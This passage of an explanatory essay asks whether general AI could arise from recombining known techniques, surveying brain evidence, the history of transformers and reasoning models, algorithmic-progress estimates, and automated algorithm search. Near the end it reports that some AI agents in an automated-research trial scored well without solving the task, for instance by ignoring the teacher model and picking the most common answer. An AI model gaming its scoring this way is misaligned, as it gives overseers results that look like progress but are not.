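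In 2000 the group reported that many cells in this rewired cortex responded to edges at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. Cells that preferred similar angles lay close together, although the map was less orderly than a normal one. To test whether ferrets could use the visual signals reaching this cortex, the researchers rewired only one hemisphere in another group. They trained the animals to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound, showing the light where its signals reached only the normal hemisphere. They then removed the ordinary visual route into the rewired hemisphere and showed the light on the other side. The ferrets went to the spout for light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals no longer saw the light on that side.

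So a patch of cortex can take on much of another patch's job because of the input it receives. But the disorderly map suggests that the auditory cortex kept some of its own properties. The experiment also only exchanged one sense for another, so it doesn't show that any piece of cortex could learn to plan or speak.

Neuron counts also rule out a strictly uniform cortex. In the chimpanzee that Collins and colleagues examined, the primary visual cortex had 10 per cent of the cortical surface but 20 per cent of the neurons, while the motor areas had few neurons for their size. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* compares 18 areas and describes quantitative differences between zones. In humans, the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead, is much more developed than in monkeys. *The prefrontal cortex* links this to more abstract thought and to connecting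 events that are far apart in time, though it also finds that basic functions form a continuum between the two species.

These differences are compatible with one learning algorithm running with different settings in different places. As with language models, good settings may be hard to find.

No one knows what the common algorithm is, either. Neuroscientists know several rules by which synapses strengthen and weaken, but not how those rules combine to teach a person chess. The algorithm is old and every mammal has it, but it doesn't yet count as a known part, because engineers can't write it down. Even a detailed map of an animal's neurons may not be enough to explain its behaviour. Biologists published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986 and still can't derive all of the worm's behaviour from it. Engineers may not need the brain's own algorithm if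 gradient descent can produce the same abilities, but they would have to show this by building a system that has those abilities, not by studying the anatomy of the cortex.

### What tells the cortex what to learn?

Byrnes accepts that the cortex is fairly uniform and places much of the inherited detail elsewhere in the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem contains the cortex, the hippocampus (important for memory), the striatum (important for choosing actions) and the cerebellum. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone explains how Byrnes thinks the two work together.

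The steering subsystem has its own sensory circuits, including the superior colliculus, which detects motion, threats and face-like shapes before the cortex has learned what a face is. Byrnes uses the term "Thought Assessors" for the circuits that learn to predict innate reactions, like the flinch at the word "spider", and suspects there are hundreds or thousands of them.

Laughter is one of his most detailed examples. A circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns in the cortex come before the laugh. As the child's understanding grows, the same inherited rule can apply to more abstract situations, such as a social threat that turns out to be harmless, and eventually a joke.

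Experiments support parts of this account. Researchers have found circuits for laughter-like play calls in tickled rats. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons signal whether a note was closer to the tutor's song than expected. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that train different compartments of a learning centre, so an animal can have many separate teaching signals. Marblestone admits the theory is "far from validated in its details".

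Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use the division to explain why the steering regions of the mouse brain have so many types of cell. One recent map of the whole mouse brain distinguishes more than 5,300 types, according to Siegel (2023), in *Scientists unveil first complete cellular map of adult mouse brain*. Chen and Macosko relate the number of cell types T in a region to its number of neurons N by a power law:

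T = c × N^k

In the learning regions, k is below 1, so these regions can gain enormous numbers of neurons with few new types. In the steering regions, they put k above 1, so doubling the neurons more than doubles the types. They compare steering circuits to the business logic in a company's software, which needs many special rules for tax and refunds that can't be derived from a general principle. Swallowing alone requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles and accounts for breathing.

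They use this to explain how the human cortex could grow to twice the size of the chimpanzee cortex in six million years. Progenitor cells made more copies of the same template, and the genome needed little new design information.

Their paper reinterprets existing maps without adding new measurements, and it has not been peer reviewed. They took the two subsystems from Byrnes and thank him for extensive discussions, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation. Their main comparison is between regions of the mouse brain, so it can't directly show what happened to each region as brains grew larger over evolutionary time.

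The brain's steering side, which includes the hypothalamus, may have changed in humans too. AZoLifeSciences' *Study Sheds Light on Development and Evolution of the Human Hypothalamus* (2025) describes a comparison of developing mammals in which the hypothalamus kept its general pattern but its mix of neurons changed. The researchers suggest that such changes support advanced social behaviour. If so, a larger cortex does not fully explain the difference between humans and other mammals.

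This is the least encouraging version for engineers of the claim that humans share their parts with other animals. The steering circuits are ancient, but each has a specific function, and understanding one helps little with understanding the next. Many control bodily functions, such as swallowing, that an artificial system doesn't need. Nobody knows how many of the others human intelligence depends on.

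### Candidates for a new part

Several researchers think that humans have a mental operation that other animals lack. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed in 2002 that recursion might be the only component of language unique to humans. Recursion lets an operation apply to its own results. Chomsky calls the basic operation *merge*. It takes two items and makes a set of them, and the set can then be an item in a further set:

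merge(the, dog) = {the, dog}

merge(saw, {the, dog}) = {saw, {the, dog}}

Repeating merge produces a hierarchy of any depth, which a plain string of words doesn't have. Chomsky and Robert Berwick have argued that merge could have arisen from a small genetic change within roughly the last 200,000 years. If they are right, evolution's last step was sudden and small. Merge is also a well-understood operation. The programming language Lisp has built nested structures out of pairs since around 1960. That didn't enable Lisp programs to use English, so merge would have to work together with a great deal else.

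In their 2008 paper *Darwin's Mistake*, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that the gap between human and animal minds lies in relational reasoning. They accept that animals notice when two things look alike. But they doubt that any animal recognises that two relations are alike when the objects have nothing visible in common, such as a key opening a lock and a tin opener opening a tin. A chimpanzee called Sarah appeared to solve problems of this kind, but they think she could have used simpler strategies.

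If this is the missing part, engineers may have obtained it without designing it. In a 2023 study by Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, the language model GPT-3 did as well as or better than college students on several tests of analogy. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replied that GPT models of the time did much worse on unfamiliar variants, such as letter puzzles with a reordered alphabet, while people did about as well as before. The dispute is about how general the ability was in those models, none of which had been given a module for it.

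The best systematic data concern memory for order. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) collected 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, an animal gets food for responding after a red light followed by a green one, but not after other sequences. The animals kept confusing red–green with green–red and green–green, sometimes even after thousands of trials. People learn such tasks almost perfectly within tens of trials. A model in which each light leaves a fading trace could reproduce the animals' mistakes. The traces record roughly how long ago and for how long each colour appeared, but not the order as such. Across 68 data sets, the model's average error was 5.9 percentage points.

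These results are a problem for a pure capacity theory, because an animal with billions of neurons should have room for a sequence of two items. Monkeys can learn to touch as many as seven pictures in a fixed order, but this doesn't show that they remember a sequence of events. All the pictures stay on the screen, so a monkey could learn each picture's rank instead. Recording exact order is trivial for a computer, and even microgpt has parameters that represent the position of each letter.

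Cantlon and Piantadosi object that theories that each name a different decisive part can't all be right, and that a new part for grammar would not explain mathematics or tools. Children also have to learn most of these skills. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, citing Kevin Laland and Amanda Seed, mentions another possibility, that every human cognitive trait might exist in some other species but only humans have them all. This would be a biological counterpart of the combination claim, and the difficulty would lie in how the parts are arranged. Laland and Seed (2021) write in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* that this uniqueness "remains poorly understood".

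Some of the genes involved in human brain development are clearly new. ARHGAP11B arose when an older gene was partly duplicated after the human lineage had separated from the chimpanzee's. In mouse embryos, it increased the number of progenitor cells and sometimes produced folds in the normally smooth cortex. Marmoset fetuses with the gene grew a larger cortex. NOTCH2NL, a group of partial copies of another gene, keeps human progenitor cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons.

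The best-known human-specific genes for brain growth increase the number of cells of types that other animals also have. Schmitz et al. (2026) compared developing human, macaque and mouse brains and found that the initial classes of neuron were broadly the same, but the regulation of genes within matching types had changed widely. This evidence favours scaling, but biologists can see extra cells in a growing embryo, whereas a mutation that slightly improved how synapses learn would be much harder to detect.

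### How much of it is culture?

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises the view of Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. He thinks researchers are wrong to look for its source inside individual minds. The academic article *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) explicitly contrasts sharing information with innate brainpower and raw computational capacity.

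Henrich often cites explorers who had big brains but lacked the culture they needed to survive. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people knew how to make safe. The explorers didn't follow the whole procedure, and they wasted away while eating it every day. Their party couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over generations.

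In the main comparison between children and apes, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a gaze, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes about 35 per cent. Henrich takes this to mean that small children are not much better than apes at working things out alone but are far better at learning from others.

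Critics answered that the apes, unlike the children, had to deal with an adult of another species. The apes may also have had much less experience with such games. Two-year-olds are still growing, so equal scores on physical problems at that age don't prove that adult human and ape brains are equally good at them.

Archaeological evidence also suggests that people had brains capable of a writing-like system long before they had writing. According to *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* (2026), rows of marks that people made in Central Europe could carry about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform. Proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia, appeared about 35,000 years later. The comparison is based on the statistics of the marks, and nobody knows what they meant.

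According to Henrich, much of what makes an adult intelligent is learned content rather than program. Engineers don't have to rediscover this content, because people have written a lot of it down and language models learn from those texts. But Henrich's account requires a brain that can absorb culture. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised an infant chimpanzee, Viki, in their home much like a child. After years of training, she could say about four words. A chimpanzee's throat and mouth are poorly suited to speech, and other apes have since learned many more signs and symbols, but none has picked up a human language as children do.

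## Have advances in AI come from recombining known techniques?

The people who built recent AI systems published many of their steps, so we can check the combination claim more directly against the history of AI than against the brain. The two advances that matter most for current systems are the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, and reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer.

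### Where the transformer came from

Before 2017, most leading translation programs were recurrent networks, often of a type from 1997 called long short-term memory (LSTM). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A forty-word sentence takes forty steps, and the summary has to retain any necessary information from the first word through all of them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described a network that dropped the running summary and processed all the words at once.

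Their transformer makes three lists of numbers for each word, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it multiplies that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and mixes the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key. If a word's scores against three words are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

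Most of the parts were already in print:

- Seppo Linnainmaa described efficient backpropagation in a master's thesis of 1970 that made no reference to neural networks, according to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). It became popular for training them after 1986.
- Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, added attention to a recurrent network. It could then search the source sentence for relevant words instead of squeezing the whole sentence into one list of fixed length.
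- He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, added the input of each block of layers to its output. These residual connections let them train networks of 152 layers.
- Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, rescaled the activity in each layer to keep training stable.

The transformer's closest precursor appeared a year earlier. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model got the best result at the time on a standard test, with almost ten times fewer parameters than earlier work. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the paper, later proposed replacing recurrence with attention in the transformer project.

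Vaswani and colleagues believed their model was the first to turn one sequence into another using attention alone. They also ran eight smaller attention operations in parallel, and divided the scores by √d because softmax has almost no gradient when scores are large. These additions take a few lines of code, and the main step was to remove the recurrent and convolutional layers that earlier models used. The smaller of their two models beat the best earlier English–German system, which combined several networks, with about 23 times less training computation.

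Carmack expected people to find clear antecedents of AGI in old papers, and the transformer has one from the early 1990s. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) reviews its formal connection to Jürgen Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers. These networks write to a table of connection strengths W as they read, adding the product of a value v and a key k at each step:

W ← W + v kᵀ

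Reading the table with a query q gives Wq = Σ v (k · q), which is attention without the softmax. But researchers worked out this equivalence only in 2021, when transformers were already widely used. Recognising an antecedent afterwards doesn't help researchers find the next design.

### Where reasoning models came from

OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained a similar model, R1. The method has three main ingredients. The first is a language model trained to predict text. OpenAI had trained a transformer this way in 2018. The second is chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that eight worked examples in the prompt raised a large model's score on school mathematics problems from 18 to 57 per cent.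 The third is reinforcement learning. In 1992, Ronald Williams had published a basic rule for making rewarded outputs more probable.

DeepSeek's researchers put these in a loop. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer, and a simple program checks the final answers. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so. In one experiment, they gave the model no worked solutions to imitate, and its success rate on problems from a difficult school competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

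All three ingredients were several years old by then. The discovery was that such a simple reward was enough, which it probably would not have been much earlier. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A model that solves a problem 15 per cent of the time has a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, that chance is about 1 in 60,000, and training has almost nothing to reinforce, so trying the method on much weaker models would probably have given little sign that it could work.

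*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, 18 months of improvement came from training after pretraining.

### The hindsight problem

Almost any invention looks like a recombination afterwards, so both histories are weaker evidence for the combination claim than they seem. A steam engine, for example, can be described as a boiler, a cylinder and a piston. Someone analyzing a finished design looks only for earlier versions of the parts it has. They can ignore the many techniques of 2016 that led nowhere, and they can describe a new part as a variant of an old one.

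A fairer test would fix the list of primitives before the advance:

1. On a set date, write down every technique that counts as known, at a fixed level of detail.
2. Wait for an advance.
3. Describe the advance using only the list, and count what is left over.
4. Count the equally plausible combinations that people tried without success.

Nobody listed the known techniques before the transformer was invented, and a list compiled now will favour the parts that turned out to matter. A rough list of what was known at the end of 2016 would be missing only the division by √d and the parallel attention operations. A list from the end of 2013 would also lack residual connections, layer normalisation and attention in translation. So the transformer recombined techniques that were known six months earlier, several of which were not known four years earlier.

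Reasoning models do better. A list from the end of 2022 contains all three ingredients, nearly two years before o1.

The transformer's result shows a gap in the argument from history. Every future system could be a recombination of techniques from the year before while the list keeps growing, and today's list could still lack something that AGI needs. The combination claim requires today's list to be complete. (An automated search gives a cleaner test, because its programmers have to write down the operations before it starts.)

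### The bitter lesson

Neither advance would have achieved much without large increases in computation. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but then progress slowed, and a more general method that could use more computation overtook those programs.

Sutton's examples start in the 1970s. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep Blue defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Search also succeeded in Go about twenty years later, combined with learning from self-play. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed edge detectors.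 Sutton concluded that search and learning are the methods that keep improving as computation grows.

This account of the history is broadly right but selective. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that the networks that won in computer vision had a human insight built into their design, namely that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. People also have to find the methods that scale. LSTMs were general, learned from data and improved with more computation, but transformers improved faster as computation increased.

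### How much have algorithms improved?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs for the same performance. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large suggests a long series of inventions.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those inventions. They replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the replacements increased the computation by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Known improvements overlap, so combining them yields less than their separate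 results suggest.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. In both, the error above an unavoidable minimum fell as a power of the computation C, but with different exponents:

LSTM: error = a × C^(−α)

transformer: error = b × C^(−β), with β larger than α

If we set the two errors equal, the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − α/β). In the experiments, it was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Projecting these curves to the computation typical of notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers. A 2022 correction to the rule for dividing computation between model size and data contributes a further 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes account for 88 per cent of a total 3,360-fold gain.

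These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of total computation). The 3,360-fold total applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 100,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at only 10- to 50-fold at large scale. The conclusion that the advantage grows with scale is safer than any particular multiple.

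Because of that growth, a design can look like a modest improvement in a small experiment and be decisive in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues add that some designs might even do worse than existing ones at small scale. Researchers who can only run small tests could therefore discard a design as important as the transformer.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, started from test results instead. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, and assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation F as

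capability = k × ln F + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. From three families of Meta's LLaMA models they estimated k at 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The three families separately gave 5, 4 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty was 1 to 50. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which is what Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

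*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives a still higher figure. It tracks which model needed the least computing power to train at each level of test performance between 2023 and 2025, and finds that efficiency rose 16- to 60-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
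|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation for the same prediction error, 2012–2023, mostly extrapolated | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models, without distilled ones | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach each test score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for matching a level of performance that another model has already reached. A developer can do that with little computation by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and MIRI's figure doesn't count the larger model's computation. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out. MIRI's figure also includes the training that turns a text predictor into a reasoning model, whereas Gundlach and colleagues studied only the prediction stage and ran no experiments on data. Test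 scores can also rise because developers train for the tests. Forecasts that start from a computation budget for AGI, such as Ajeya Cotra's, are sensitive to the rate they use.

Better data may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and a co-author trained small models using every combination of seven published model designs and seven public text datasets, one of each per year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest dataset reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and the newest design by a factor of only 3.7. They warn that many design changes were made to get larger training runs to work at all, a benefit their experiments were too small to show.

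Nanochat is a similar case. According to Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from fitting the software to the hardware, and 5 from better learning algorithms. The split is a guess, and he says he is no expert on the subject.

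These measurements give Carmack's view some support, because they suggest that most of the progress came from a few important ideas, plus data and scale. But if progress depends on a few ideas, the next one could take a long time to find.

### What researchers say is missing

Several prominent researchers think that today's list of techniques is incomplete. Sutton calls for agents that never stop learning, an ability known as continual learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He meant partly that they need far more examples, which researchers call poor sample efficiency.

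Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what their own actions would change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has named continual learning, long-term planning and memory as gaps, and thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs.

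ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests parts of this. It puts a system into an unfamiliar game without instructions. The system has to discover what its actions do and what counts as winning, and it scores higher if it needs fewer actions. People can solve all the games. At launch, the best score among leading AI models was 0.50 per cent.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This is the like-for-like figure because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing a long record of past events.

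Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. The higher score suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was keeping track of what had happened, which OpenAI handled with extra software around the same model. Both results favour the combination claim, at least for small games with exact rules. They are much weaker evidence about the physical world, LeCun's main concern.

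The scores measure how much play a finished system needs, not how much data went into training it, so they also don't settle the question of sample efficiency. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by the early teens. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, some 150,000 times as many. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better at learning from limited data, and thinks developers have mostly given them wider and better data. The need for so much data may not prevent AGI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would slow very rapid AI progress without stopping it.

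Results on research are mixed. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems with checkable answers, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases with an earlier model are weak evidence, but the mixed results fit the training method. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers should help most where someone can write a checker, and nobody has a reliable one for whether a research project was worthwhile.

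None of these benchmarks tests continual learning. Astra can keep notes during a game, but the game doesn't require it to retain a skill for months while it learns hundreds of others. If notes and a longer record are enough to retain skills that way, continual learning is a combination of known parts. But if the weights have to keep changing, engineers will need a way to stop new learning from damaging old skills, which is close to one of the open problems on Carmack's slides.

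## Can an automated search find a learning algorithm?

If AGI needs only the right combination of known techniques, a computer could look for it by trying combinations. Suppose researchers agreed on a list of 200 primitives and somehow knew that AGI needed ten of them. The number of possible sets is

200! / (10! × 190!) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶

At a million experiments a year, testing all of them would take about 22 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. If the order of the techniques also matters, each set can be arranged in 3.6 million ways, and the number of experiments rises to about 8 × 10²².

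The search becomes easy if each right technique improves the result by itself. Researchers could then test all 200, keep the best, test the remaining 199 alongside it, and so on. They would need at most 200 + 199 + … + 191 = 1,955 experiments, or about 17 hours at the same rate. Real techniques fall somewhere in between. Attention helped as soon as researchers added it to translation networks, but reinforcement learning for reasoning probably needed capable language models first.

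### Cheap tests and expensive methods

A search can afford more candidates if each test is small, but small tests are biased against methods that pay off only at scale. Suppose that two methods have these error rates, where C is the computation as a multiple of the smallest test:

old method: error = 0.4 × C^(−0.10)

new method: error = 0.8 × C^(−0.15)

In the smallest test, the new method is wrong 80 per cent of the time and the old one 40 per cent. With a million times as much computation, both are wrong about 10 per cent of the time. With a trillion times as much, the new method is wrong 1.3 per cent of the time and the old one 2.5 per cent. A search that ranks candidates by the smallest test will reject the new method, even though it does better with the most computation. Testing every candidate with a million times the computation would still show the two methods tied, and the same budget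 would cover a millionth as many candidates.

These numbers are invented, but the transformer's measured advantage over older networks also grew with scale. Researchers can test a method at several small sizes and extend the curve to larger ones, which works as long as the curve keeps its shape.

### Evolving a program from school mathematics

An automated search is a fairer test of the combination claim than the history of AI, because it has to start from a written list of parts. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave a computer 65 high-school-level mathematical operations, such as adding, multiplying and taking a sine. They deliberately left out derivatives and everything specific to machine learning.

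Each candidate was a program in three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict gives an answer for an example, and Learn changes the memory once the right answer is known. All three parts started empty in the main experiments, and the computer repeated this cycle:

1. Pick ten programs at random from a population of 100 to 1,000, and copy the one with the best score.
2. Alter the copy, usually by inserting, removing or changing an instruction, or by rewriting one of the three parts at random.
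3. Test the copy, add it to the population and remove the oldest program.

Good programs were extremely rare. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written one, even after the researchers had limited the programs to the necessary operations and the right length. Evolutionary search found acceptable programs five times as often as random search on this task, and its lead grew as the tasks became harder. On nonlinear data, random search found nothing, while evolutionary search produced a two-layer neural network and the backpropagation to train it, though again with a restricted set of operations and a fixed program length.

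The main experiments dropped those restrictions. The task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs, which the researchers had reduced from 3,072 numbers each to between 8 and 256. With tasks this small, one processor core could get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. At that rate, 10,000 cores running for five days, the usual length of a run, would get through 9 to 43 trillion programs, including duplicates that the software recognises and skips.

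In 13 of 20 such experiments, the result beat a standard two-layer network on new pairs of objects. After tuning, the best program classified 84.1 per cent of full-sized pictures correctly, compared with 82.2 per cent for the network and 77.7 per cent for a simpler linear method. It added noise to its input, scaled its gradients to a fixed length and accumulated its weights during training, which are similar to techniques people had already published.

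So a fixed list of very small parts was enough to produce real machine learning, and partial successes guided the search to it. But people still supplied the training loop, the labelled examples and the score. The format also limited programs to one example at a time and allowed no loops, so they couldn't express some standard techniques, and the search would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) describes the general trade-off. Any built-in assumption may be wrong and exclude a good design, but a search with fewer assumptions wastes more computation on programs that do nothing interesting.

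### A learning rule that people didn't design

DeepMind's researchers built more into their search and got a better result. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually predicts how much reward will follow and corrects the prediction when it sees what happens. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), the researchers tried to have a computer discover both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), published in *Nature*.

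Their agent is a neural network that chooses actions and also outputs lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network, the learning rule, receives the agent's outputs and rewards and sets a target for each output. The agent moves towards these targets by gradient descent. After several such updates, the software calculates how a small change to the learning rule would have affected the agent's later rewards, and adjusts the rule to increase them. This method therefore finds which way to adjust every number in the rule, whereas AutoML-Zero got only one score from each test.

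The search for the first rule, Disco57, used 57 Atari games and ran on 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips for 64 hours. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule reached an average score of 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier rules designed by people. (A score of 0 means random play and 1 means a human tester, and the average leaves out the top and bottom quarters.) The rule also worked on other sets of games not used in the search, and a second rule, discovered on a wider range of games, performed better still. Oh and colleagues found that the unlabelled numbers had come to signal events a moderate time ahead, such as a large reward or a change in how varied the agent's actions would be.

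This is better evidence of novelty than AutoML-Zero, because nobody had told the agent to predict those things. But people still chose the framework for the discovery. They supplied the neural networks, gradient descent, the games and the rewards, and kept a conventional estimate of each action's value. The rule consists of network weights, so part of this learning algorithm is learned content. A short program could find such a rule even if nobody could write the rule down.

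### Letting a language model make the changes

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, also evolves programs, but a language model writes the variations. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the model repeatedly rewrites some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the new versions. In principle, the search space includes every possible program.

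DeepMind said that thousands of samples from the language model were enough, and that a single evaluation could use around 100 hours of computing. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with AutoML-Zero's trillions of programs, but the language model clearly narrows the search. It was trained on a lot of human code and mathematics, so most of its changes at least make sense.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists better data-centre scheduling, faster code for matrix multiplication and improved circuit designs among AlphaEvolve's results. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969. DeepMind has also applied it to learning algorithms. According to *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, it produced a new variant of regret minimisation, a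 method for games with hidden information, such as poker, in which a program gradually favours actions that would have worked better in earlier play. The new variant outperformed the best existing ones, but it is still a form of regret minimisation.

People contribute a lot to each result. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) lists expert instructions, a starting program and the evaluator as human contributions. Writing the evaluator can be the hardest part. In the work behind *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), subject experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. For AGI, someone would have to write an evaluator that can detect when a system is slightly closer to general intelligence than the last one, and that uses little enough compute to run thousands of times.

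### AI agents as researchers

An AI agent that can choose its own experiments might need less of this help. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with nine copies of its Claude Opus 4.6 model, which it called automated alignment researchers. Their task was to find ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak teacher and a properly trained strong model. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in a week by refining published methods. The agents closed 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000.

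That is a large improvement on an open research problem, but the agents achieved it on small models, with results scored automatically. When Anthropic tried their best method on a production model, it found no statistically significant gain. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, such as ignoring the teacher and picking the most common answer. Human researchers might be tempted by such shortcuts too, but the agents could try far more of them.

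The two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues had no automatic score, and the original researchers rejected the agents' results. A run on one of the questions with a different company's model had a similar outcome.

Anthropic's training-code task is at the other extreme, because it can be scored just by timing the code. The company gives a model working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and asks for a faster version. It estimates that a human expert would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

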